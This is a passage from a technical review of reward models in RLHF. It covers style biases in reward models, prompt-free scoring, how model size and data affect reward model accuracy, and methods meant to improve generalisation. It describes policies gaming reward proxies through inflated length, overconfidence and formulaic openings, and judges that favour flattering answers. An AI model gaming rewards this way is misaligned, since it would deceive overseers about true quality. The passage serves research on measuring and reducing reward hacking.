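Changing one feature while keeping the rest of the answer the same gives better evidence of cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, using 100 prompts for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that the model had written both versions. In one jargon example, a plain remark about healthy blood pressure became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters.

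The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them almost as often. The reward models also chose agreeable answers no more often than people did. Ordinary language models prompted to act as judges chose the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

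Some of these preferences were already in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, labellers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn such slight imbalances into much stronger preferences.

Their test can't quite establish this. Fitted to the jargon figure alone, the Bradley-Terry model would give jargon log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, which fairly reflects the labels. But if two answers differ only in jargon, even 0.18 points decides the pair, so a reward model that had learned exactly what the labels contained would choose the answer with jargon every time. How often a reward model picks a feature is therefore a poor measure of how much weight it gives that feature. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a more informative measure,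 which includes how far the score gap changes after an edit to only the surface of an answer.

### How a length cue becomes reward hacking

A policy can overuse lists and jargon even if the reward model has learned the labellers' average tastes correctly, because optimisation magnifies small gaps in score. With β at 0.1, the 0.64-point gap that the list figure implies multiplies the likelihood of an answer with a list, relative to an equally good one without, by about 600.

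*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the exploitation of writing style, and especially of length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words, whatever they say. Given two equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, it predicts a 55% chance that a person will prefer the longer one. This bias would be hard to notice on a benchmark. Now suppose the starting policy's answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100, and that length is unrelated to quality. The optimal policy's mean length rises by the variance times the reward per word, divided by β:

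> 10,000 × 0.002 / 0.1 = 200 words

The average answer is now 600 words long and scores 0.4 points higher without being any better. The KL divergence is only 2 nats.

Answers grow similarly longer in real training runs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard RLHF improved the chat quality of Qwen3-8B but doubled its average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward that took length into account also improved quality, with an average of 1,178 tokens, so quality could improve without the extra length.

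Developers have tried to remove length bias from reward models, but have only partly succeeded. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 between score and answer length for two released 8-billion-parameter models that it describes as trained to have no length bias. Part of the correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

Penalising length directly can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The team thinks optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which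 the reward model also favoured. The effect might also have arisen without a second bias in the reward model, because shorter answers may leave less room to express doubt or work towards a fact. Under either explanation, a developer who checked only answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

### Judging an answer without its prompt

A reward model can detect an answer's length, formatting and confident tone without using the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reward model depends on the answer alone by keeping each pair of answers and replacing the prompt with others from the dataset. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and two of the datasets it was trained on. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores stayed centred on its original value, even though the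 answers no longer matched the prompts.

Mao and colleagues trace this to the training data and the loss. The two answers in a training pair usually appear nowhere else in the data. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score moves further above the other's, and a reward model can widen that gap without using the prompt.

They therefore split the score gap between answers A and B into two parts:

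> gap(x, A, B) = prompt-free gap(A, B) + prompt-related gap(x, A, B)

The prompt-free gap is the reward model's preference when the prompt is unknown. They define it as the number d for which

> average over prompts x of 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap(x, A, B) − d))) = 1/2

Subtracting d removes the average advantage of one answer over the other, so any advantage that remains depends on the prompt. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and A leads by three points on one and by one point on the other. Then d is 2, and most of A's lead comes from the answer alone. If A instead leads by two points on one prompt and trails by two on the other, d is 0, and the preference depends entirely on the prompt.

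The left-hand side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find d without training another model. Because the formula averages probabilities instead of scores, one prompt with a very large gap can't dominate the result. Each prompt's weight should depend on how likely it was to produce these two answers, but that likelihood is usually unknown. Mao and colleagues therefore give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among a sample of other prompts.

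At each step, their training method calculates d, the prompt-free gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and updates the reward model only on pairs where d is small or negative. It returns the other pairs to the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. They reason that if the model already ranks a pair correctly because the preferred answer is longer, more training on that pair may only strengthen the preference for length.

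Mao and colleagues tested this on deliberately flawed data with a 1-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Prompt-free method |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Extra pairs ask for the longest or shortest possible answer, with the original labels reversed | 46.4% | 51.6% |

The figures are average accuracy on RewardBench. Ordinary training reached 52.0% without the extra pairs in the second test, and adding them lowered its accuracy by more than five points. The pairs shouldn't harm a reward model that takes the prompt into account, since the new instruction accounts for the changed labels.

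The method also helped on ordinary data. With 300,000 public preference pairs, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for an earlier method aimed at the same problem. In a separate test, best-of-32 sampling with the new reward model won 44.7% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 35.8%. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the reward is the sum of its two parts.

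The prompt-swapping test understates how much reward models' scores depend on the prompt. If two answers are about tenancy law and the new prompt asks for a soup recipe, both are useless, and it isn't clear what the gap between their scores should be. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) instead compared each answer's score under its own prompt with its scores under four random prompts. Across five public reward models, 88% to 99% of answers scored highest under their own prompt, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

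Both results can be true, because a wrong prompt can lower both answers' scores by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. Reward models can evidently detect off-topic answers. RLHF requires the harder task of using the prompt to choose between two on-topic answers, and the best models on RMGAP still made many mistakes at this.

### Data, objective or model size

These faults could come from the data, in which case developers would have to collect different comparisons. They could also come from the Bradley-Terry objective, which would require changing the loss, or from the limited capacity of small models, which would require training larger reward models.

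There is good evidence that the shortcuts reward models learn depend on their training data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models for mathematics gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions, so a preference for length is not built into the method. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. After further training, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by four or five points for lists and agreement, which the reward models had not overvalued to begin with. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so they would not have shown either the improvement or the overcorrection.

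The case against the objective is weaker. Mao and colleagues are right that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require a reward model to use the prompt, but other losses may have the same problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared several losses on the same answers with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and measured how far an answer's score fell when they paired it with a wrong prompt. The score fell by about 2.0 standard deviations with the Bradley-Terry loss, and by 1.95 when they trained the model to output 1 for preferred answers and 0 for rejected ones. It fell by about 2.8 when they trained the model on people's graded ratings, so more detailed labels made more difference than a new loss on the same binary labels. This may not hold at every model size, since the fall with the 1-or-0 labels was only 0.71 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

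Small size can't be the whole explanation either. Mao and colleagues found the unchanged gaps in a model with 8 billion parameters, and one of the four reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues studied had 27 billion. Verhoeven and colleagues checked only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show whether much larger models memorise differently.

An experiment could separate the three causes by planting a shortcut of known strength. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* describes suitable data, in which the same flattering opening appears on 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. Pairs where only the preferred answer has the opening outnumber the reverse by 16 to 1 (0.8² against 0.2²). If the opening is otherwise unrelated to quality, the labels support a bonus of log 16, or about 2.8 points. If reward models of every size, trained with every loss, added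 about 2.8 points, the data would be the cause. If only small models added a larger bonus, that would point to capacity. If the bonus changed with the loss while the labels stayed the same, that would point to the objective.

Such an experiment would show where a shortcut comes from, but not whether a policy can be safely trained against a reward corrected for it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. To tell the difference, the tester has to train a policy against the corrected reward and measure features of its answers besides the one corrected. They found no such evidence reported for any of the 30 published remedies they reviewed.

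## Whether smaller reward models generalise worse than larger ones

Limited capacity would be the easiest to fix of the three suspected causes of shortcuts, because developers could train larger reward models. Many of the failures described so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But large and small reward models usually also differ in base model, data and training method, so a fair test has to vary only the size.

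Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, ran such a test while building a family of reasoning models at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They trained four reward models on the same 82,000 preference pairs, starting from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (7B, 14B and so on for short). The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench in per cent:

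| Size | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 | 90.54 | 95.64 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 | 91.76 | 97.09 |
| 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |

With ten times as many parameters, the reward model's error rate fell from 8.0% to 4.9%. It fell least on difficult chat, where the wrong answers have subtle flaws.

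The base model also affected the score. A reward model built from the newer Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 91.72, just below the 7B model built from Qwen2.5. The team suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code rather than general preferences.

### Policies trained against small and large reward models

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also trained a 7B policy against reward models of different sizes and tested it on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests. ArenaHard's style-controlled score statistically removes the effect of length and formatting.

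The 72B reward model produced the policy with the best style-controlled score. The policy trained against the 7B model scored substantially lower once the benchmark controlled for style. It had raised its reward by writing longer answers, whereas the answers of the policy trained against the 72B model stayed about the same length. Training against the larger model also raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by about 3 points more, but the difference in programming was less than a point.

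The team gives detailed scores for three runs against the 7B reward model. All three used a KL penalty, and each row adds a change to the one above:

| Training set-up | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Every answer counts equally, whatever its length | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Extreme rewards compressed | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

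Compressing the rewards kept training stable for 400 more steps. The ordinary score rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8, so the extra steps may have improved the style of the answers more than their content. In two runs against the 72B reward model, style control lowered the score by only 0.9 and 1.7 points. Those runs used a stronger policy that scored about 90, so the gaps between ordinary and style-controlled scores aren't directly comparable.

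Training against the 72B model was stable without any of these measures. However, the prompts came from the reward models' own preference data, so this comparison tested the models on new answers but not on new prompts.

Size also helped in programming. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained reward models of three sizes to judge programs without running them. They collected programs that an 8B policy had written during reinforcement learning, and paired those that passed every unit test with those that failed at least one. They then used each reward model to train a fresh copy of the same policy:

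| Reward model | Trained policy | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 78.8 |
| 4B | 37.2 | 39.8 | 82.9 |
| 8B | 38.6 | 44.2 | 84.1 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over four programming benchmarks, and RM-Bench tests reward models on fixed pairs. The policy scored 25.0 before training and 37.0 after training with the unit tests as the reward. Training with either of the two larger reward models therefore gave slightly better results than training with the tests those models had learned from. The team's explanation is that a graded score gives the policy more to learn from than a pass or a fail.

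Increasing the reward model from 1.7B to 8B added 6.0 points to best-of-8 but only 3.2 to the trained policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* found a similar pattern on reasoning tasks with reward models of 9B and 32B. The larger one improved PPO, but by much less than it improved best-of-n. The paper suggests two possible causes. One is errors in the learned reward, in which case larger reward models lose some of their advantage as the policy moves towards answers they rank less accurately. The other is the reinforcement learning method, which may fail to make full use of a reward that is good enough.

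### Larger judges of creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a similar comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, but for creative writing, which has no unit tests. Their gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for short stories. They trained generative reward models of 0.6B to 14B parameters, from the same family, on its judgements. Each reward model then compared pairs of new stories from a policy, and the policy learned from those comparisons through an online form of DPO.

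Half of the reward models gave a verdict directly and half wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge compared stories from all the resulting policies, and the team turned its choices into Elo ratings. The table shows the highest rating that a 4B policy reached with each of the larger reward models:

| Reward model | Direct verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1549 | 1507 |
| 14B | 1719 | 1451 |

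With a 4B reward model that gave direct verdicts, the same policy reached a rating of 1488. The team fitted a formula across 16 combinations of policy, reward model and verdict type. In that formula, each doubling of the reward model's size adds 136 points to the policy's rating for direct-verdict reward models and 116 points for reasoning ones. At a 136-point lead, the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 69% of the time.

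The 14B reasoning model is an exception, since its policy peaked 56 points below the 8B model's. The 8B model's lead is equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons, and it may be chance. In the team's comparisons of the two verdict types, the 95% intervals were between about 130 and 415 points wide, even without allowing for variation between repeated training runs. The exception is therefore weak evidence that larger reasoning judges are worse, but it means a developer can't assume the larger one will train the better policy.

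The general gain from size also depends on the gold judge, since a 14B model from the same family may share more of the judge's mistakes than a 0.6B model does. The judge evidently missed some faults. When a 4B policy trained against a 4B direct-verdict model, 94% of the stories it wrote at its peak rating began with the same line.

### Knowledge, flaws and taste

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, looked more closely at which judgements improve with size. Working mainly at Alibaba, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then measured how well the models predicted preferences on three kinds of test from other sources:

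- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Models of every size improved steadily with more data, and larger models did better.
- Objective tests have a correct answer, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72B model improved on all six.
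- Subjective tests record the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The 1.5B model was clearly the worst, but the 7B and 72B models were about equal, and more data didn't help at any size.

It makes sense that size matters on the objective tests. Preference pairs can teach a reward model to score correct answers higher, but a model that has learned little physics still can't identify the correct answer to a physics question. Most of that knowledge has to come from pretraining, and larger models retain more of it.

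The subjective result is harder to interpret. The team suspected that the test labels rewarded style, so they fitted a correction to each model's scores for length, lists, headings and bold text. This way, a model that ignored length would not be penalised for the labellers' preference for long answers. With the correction, the 72B model overtook the 7B model except on labels from GPT-4, where it remained slightly behind. More training data still didn't help, and the team doesn't explain why.

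The correction shows that the 72B model had learned something about content that the 7B model hadn't. But users also have preferences about style. The 72B model had learned the standards of Stack Exchange more thoroughly, and those standards favour concise answers more than many chatbot users do. Making a reward model larger can't correct a mismatch between the preferences of the people who supplied the labels and those of the people who use the chatbot.

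In the training runs, one model also came to rely less on answer length as it trained on more data. Early on, it was right on 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Its accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while its accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting. This supports the capacity explanation, although the 1.5B and 7B models also became less dependent on style with more data.

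The team separately fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, without the Stack Exchange stage. These results isolate size well, because the data were the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent, corrected for style:

| What the reward model had to identify | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a difficult knowledge question (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| The correct solution to a mathematics problem (RM-Bench) | 76.6 | 87.8 |
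| The answer without a deliberate flaw (OffsetBias) | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| The answer that chatbot users chose (PPE) | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| The less harmful answer (RMB) | 62.9 | 60.5 |

Larger reward models scored 11 points higher than smaller ones on knowledge and on one mathematics test, about 2 points higher on users' choices, and no higher on harmlessness. A second mathematics test showed almost no gain (79.0% against 79.4%), so the advantage varies even within a subject. Any single figure for the gap between small and large reward models therefore depends heavily on which tests are used.

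### Better data at a smaller size

A small reward model can beat a much larger one if it is trained on better data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that open reward models had stalled mainly because their data were narrow and poorly checked. Of the 20 highest-scoring models they examined on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels by following detailed rules, using search engines to verify facts and running code to verify programs. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with the most similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. The team repeated this cycle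 eight times.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human checking. It kept pairs whose existing label the best reward model already predicted confidently, and used language models and a reward model trained only on human-checked data to decide what to do with others.

The resulting reward models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares their average accuracy on seven benchmarks with that of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model in the comparison:

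| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the 70B model, which is about 40 times its size. The 70B model scored higher on RewardBench (95.1% against 90.3%) and on the harder second version of that benchmark (76.5% against 68.3%), but the 1.7B model did better on the other five. Its newer base model can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B Llama model also beat a much larger Llama model.

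The Qwen3 models also improved with size when trained on the same curated data, though by less at each step. When a small model with excellent data beats a large one with ordinary data, the difference in data had a larger effect than the difference in size in this case, but the result doesn't show that size is unimportant.

The choice of data made a similarly large difference in *WorldPM*, which compared 7B models each trained on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. RewardBench accuracy was 69.0% with pairs from Quora, 77.0% with Reddit and 84.4% with Stack Exchange. Choosing Stack Exchange over Quora halved the error rate, a larger reduction than the 40% NVIDIA got from a tenfold increase in model size. Even pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%.

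The Stack Exchange stage also helped models learn from small datasets. With 7,000 expert-labelled pairs, a 7B model that had gone through this stage outperformed a 72B model without it at spotting deliberate flaws (86.6% against 83.1%) and on RM-Bench mathematics (76.0% against 72.8%). It did worse on difficult knowledge questions (66.5% against 70.2%). The extra preference data apparently made up for the model's smaller size when the task was to apply a standard, but less so when it required factual knowledge.

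NVIDIA tested the 72B WorldPM model as a starting point for its own reward model. It led early in training, but ordinary Qwen2.5-72B caught up and finished ahead, scoring 95.15% on RewardBench against WorldPM's 94.08%. The WorldPM results suggest why, since the advantage of the Stack Exchange stage tended to shrink as the fine-tuning dataset grew. With about 100,000 pairs, the stage raised the 72B model's score on RewardBench's reasoning category but lowered it on both chat categories. NVIDIA's 82,000 pairs may have been enough to make the extra stage unnecessary for this benchmark.

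Some older reward models showed no benefit from size. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB for two such families. The 7B InternLM2 reward model scored 73.9 and the 20B version 73.6. The larger model scored higher on two of the benchmarks but four points lower on RMB. In the first Skywork series, an 8B model scored 77.5 and a 27B model 73.8.

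The Skywork pair is weak evidence because the smaller model was built on Llama and the larger one on a different base model, Gemma. The order also reversed when Liu and colleagues tested later versions of the two models on seven benchmarks. The 27B model averaged 71.2 and the 8B model 69.1, and the 27B model scored higher on all three benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used.

### How the judge reaches its verdict

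The benefit of size may also depend on how a reward model judges answers. Chen and colleagues trained reward models that solve a mathematics or programming task themselves before comparing two answers to it. For other requests, the models write a list of weighted criteria and judge the answers against it. The researchers trained the models first on reasoning written by stronger language models, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct judgements.

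These reasoning models improved considerably with size. Those trained from Qwen2.5 averaged 73.9 at 7B, 77.8 at 14B and 81.2 at 32B over the same three benchmarks. The training also improved larger models by a greater percentage. A second series, trained from models already specialised in reasoning, scored 69.2, 79.6 and 81.5 at the same sizes, so its 7B model did worse than the 7B model in the first series. A judge that solves the task first will often be misled if its solution is wrong, which may be why this method suits larger models better.

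A generative judge can also use more computation without having more parameters. Raising the limit on a 14B model's reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens, in both training and testing, improved its accuracy.

On RMGAP, the benchmark of answers that suit different users, very large language models had little advantage over small ones. When Zhou and Li prompted Qwen3-235B to rank all four answers at once, its pairwise accuracy was only three points above that of a 7B verifier, which uses the probability of particular words as its score. But the two models also used different scoring methods. Separating size from method changes the picture:

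| Scoring method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all four answers at once | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Give each answer its own score | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Use word probabilities (the verifier) | 66.8% | not tested |

With the same method, the larger model was 12 to 14 points more accurate, although it also came from a newer generation. At 7B, changing the method changed accuracy by up to 23 points. Ties count as mistakes, so accuracy can fall below 50%. A judge that gives each answer a rough written score often gives two answers the same score, whereas scores based on word probabilities almost never tie.

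The 235B model was also far less consistent than the 8B Skywork scalar model when the wording of a prompt changed. But the Skywork model had trained on 26 million preference pairs, while the 235B model was a general instruction-following language model. Zhou and Li conclude that a lack of capacity can't explain all the failures on RMGAP, and that brittle scoring methods cause some of them. Their results don't show how a 235B model trained as a scalar reward model would perform.

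### Small judges for stronger policies

The policy is often larger than the reward model. OpenAI trained its largest InstructGPT policy, which had 175 billion parameters, using a reward model with 6 billion. This can work if recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, but a weak reward model may miss mistakes made by a stronger policy.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem, how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained large models on labels produced by smaller ones. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small and large models this recovered. Suppose a small reward model is right on 65% of pairs, and a large one trained on human labels is right on 75%. If the large model is instead trained on the small one's labels and is right on 67%,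 it has recovered a fifth of the gap.

The study tested whether a strong reward model can learn from a weak one. The larger models usually outperformed their weak supervisors, but in reward modelling they recovered only a small part of the performance gap, much less than on most of the standard language tasks in the study. First training the larger model on the text of the comparisons, without any labels, helped somewhat. The models were from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 era, so the figures are out of date, and the study didn't train a policy against either reward model.

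More recent experiments by Raychev and colleagues trained policies against smaller judges, with better results. An 8B policy trained against a 4B judge that gave its verdict directly reached a rating of 1736, the highest of any combination. That policy peaked near the end of the run, so there was little time to see a decline. When the 4B judge reasoned first, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and then deteriorated, while a 4B policy trained against the same judge peaked at about step 320. The larger policy may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner, though the team cautions that the ratings don't establish this.

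Zhu and colleagues used their 8B code reward model to train a 14B policy, whose average score rose from 31.8 to 43.4, compared with 39.1 when unit tests supplied the reward. But the reward model had learned from labels produced by running the programs, which gave it information the policy lacked. A small reward model trained on reliable labels is in a better position than one that has to depend on its own ability to assess answers.

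Here too, the type of data mattered more than size. The 8B policy scored only 29.3 when trained against the general-purpose 8B Skywork model, compared with 35.4 when trained against the team's own 1.7B model. Part of the difference came from two safeguards missing from the Skywork run: replacing code that didn't parse with an empty answer, and giving invalid code the lowest reward. Adding both raised the Skywork policy's average to about 32.0, still below 35.4. The 1.7B model had been trained on programs written by the same kind of policy for the same problems, so it faced a smaller distribution shift.

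*Does RLHF Scale?* is more pessimistic, finding that larger policies gained less from RLHF when the size of the reward model stayed fixed. This doesn't contradict the creative-writing result, because the 8B policy could reach the highest rating partly by starting out better, even if it gained less. A smaller gain might mean that the reward model couldn't detect a strong policy's improvements, or only that the policy had fewer easy improvements left to make.

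### How far scale can take reward models

The matched comparisons suggest that larger reward models will probably rank unfamiliar answers better, especially when ranking them requires knowledge. It is less clear how much safer they will be to optimise against. If another tenfold increase in size cut errors by 40% again, as it did for NVIDIA's models, a 720B reward model would still get about 3% of RewardBench pairs wrong. In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, errors on 0.2% of random pairs were enough to ruin the result.

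NVIDIA's runs are somewhat encouraging because the policy didn't inflate its answers when trained against the 72B reward model. But in the simulated-judge experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy reward models only delayed the fall in quality. No comparison of sizes has yet shown a scalar reward model large enough to withstand unlimited optimisation.

NVIDIA's setting was also unusually favourable. A developer training a 7B or 14B policy can use a 72B reward model, but the developer of the largest available policy can't use a reward model ten times larger. That developer needs to know what happens when both models grow together. Raychev and colleagues varied the size of the policy with a 4B judge, and the size of the judge with a 4B policy, but they didn't enlarge both at once. Their fitted formula adds the two effects, so it can't show whether larger policies become better at exploiting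 larger judges.

Scale could help with answers that people can't check if larger models use their own knowledge to correct for labellers' mistakes. The objective tests in *WorldPM* offer some support, because the 72B model learned from Stack Exchange votes to prefer correct answers in other datasets. But Stack Exchange voters often know their subject and tend to favour correct answers. If labellers consistently preferred a persuasive falsehood, a larger reward model might recognise it as false, or it might predict the labellers' mistake more accurately. The poor recovery in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments makes the second outcome a serious possibility, and the newer comparisons by size didn't test for it.

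## Model designs and training methods meant to improve generalisation

A developer whose policy is already the largest model available can't fix the reward model by enlarging it, but can train it differently. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2023, and nearly all of them beat ordinary training on some test. The tests vary widely in difficulty. Most measure how often the reward model correctly ranks a fixed set of answer pairs, some briefly search for answers it overrates, and very few optimise a policy against it for long.

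### Protecting what the language model already knows

A language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for a piece of text) already capture a good deal of meaning before any preference training. The layer that outputs the score starts with random weights, so early in training the corrections it passes back to the rest of the model are partly arbitrary and can damage features that would have helped on unfamiliar data.

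Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2024 by giving the reward model a second job. Their model keeps the original layer that predicts the next word, alongside the new layer that outputs a score, and both layers use the same hidden states. Training minimises

> total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the model gives more probability to the preferred answer. α sets the balance between the two losses. A change to the hidden states that improves the scores but ruins the model's ability to write now raises the text loss.

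The team derived this loss from a hypothetical contest between a reward model trained to fit the comparisons and a policy trained to maximise reward under a KL penalty. Substituting the exact solution for the best policy gives a single loss with two extra terms, the DPO loss and a term that raises the probability of preferred answers. The reward completely determines the policy in the derivation, but in the actual method the text layer has its own weights. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that the reward model can resist exploitation by a real policy.

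The team trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, and tested them on held-out pairs from that collection and on two outside datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
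| Regularised | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Regularised | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 pairs, regularisation added 1.1 points in-distribution and 6.4 and 2.2 points on the two outside datasets. The regularised model trained on 40,000 pairs also beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both outside datasets, though not on Unified-Feedback. Freezing the hidden states gave the worst in-distribution result, about 64%, so the model needs to adapt its features to the task.

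Yang and colleagues then optimised against their reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to assign gold scores. In best-of-405 sampling, the regularised 7B proxy raised the average gold score by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. In one pass of PPO over 20,000 prompts, gold scores began to fall early with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with the regularised ones.

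The result is impressive, but the gold judge and the 7B proxies were all versions of Mistral 7B, and regularisation helped the 7B proxies most. Preserving the base model's features may also make the proxy's mistakes more like those of a judge built from the same base, in which case the gold score would not reveal them.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) later retested the method with newer Llama models and found a less uniform benefit. The method raised an 8B model's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4%, but lowered a 3B model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. The 3B model also became less accurate on in-distribution data.

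In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) added another loss to the regularised model. An ordinary reward model learns from one label for the whole answer, and that label doesn't show which part earned it. Their method also scores unfinished answers. An unfinished answer's score should equal the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the next word has a probability of 95%, adding that word can change the score by at most 0.05. A surprising word can change it much more. The added loss therefore pulls the scores before and after each word together, more strongly when the word was predictable.

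With 40,000 training pairs, the new method raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.0% to 75.8%. The 73.0% baseline came from Zhou and colleagues' reproduction of the regularised model, for which the original paper had reported 69.5%. The two results for the regularised model differ by 3.5 points, more than the 2.8 points the new method added.

The gain nearly disappeared when the team used the reward models to train policies. They used each reward model to pick the best and worst of eight answers to every prompt, ran DPO on these pairs, and scored the resulting policies with a third reward model. The average gold score was 0.676 for the policy trained with the regularised model and 0.678 for the policy trained with the new one. On about 500 prompts, the new policy won 50.6% of direct comparisons and lost 47.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

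The older method's results were more worrying on the mathematics test, where the team used small reward models to pick among answers written by Llama 3 8B. With the regularised model, accuracy rose from 45.6% at best-of-2 to 49.2% at best-of-8, then dropped to 45.0% at best-of-16. With the new loss, it peaked at 51.2% and dropped only to 50.0%. The regularised model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from another model's answers, but searching over only 16 answers undid its benefit.

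### Several reward models instead of one

Ensembles are a slightly older remedy. The developer trains several reward models on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the scores:

> mean = average score
>
> worst case = lowest score
>
> uncertainty-weighted = average score − λ × variance of the scores

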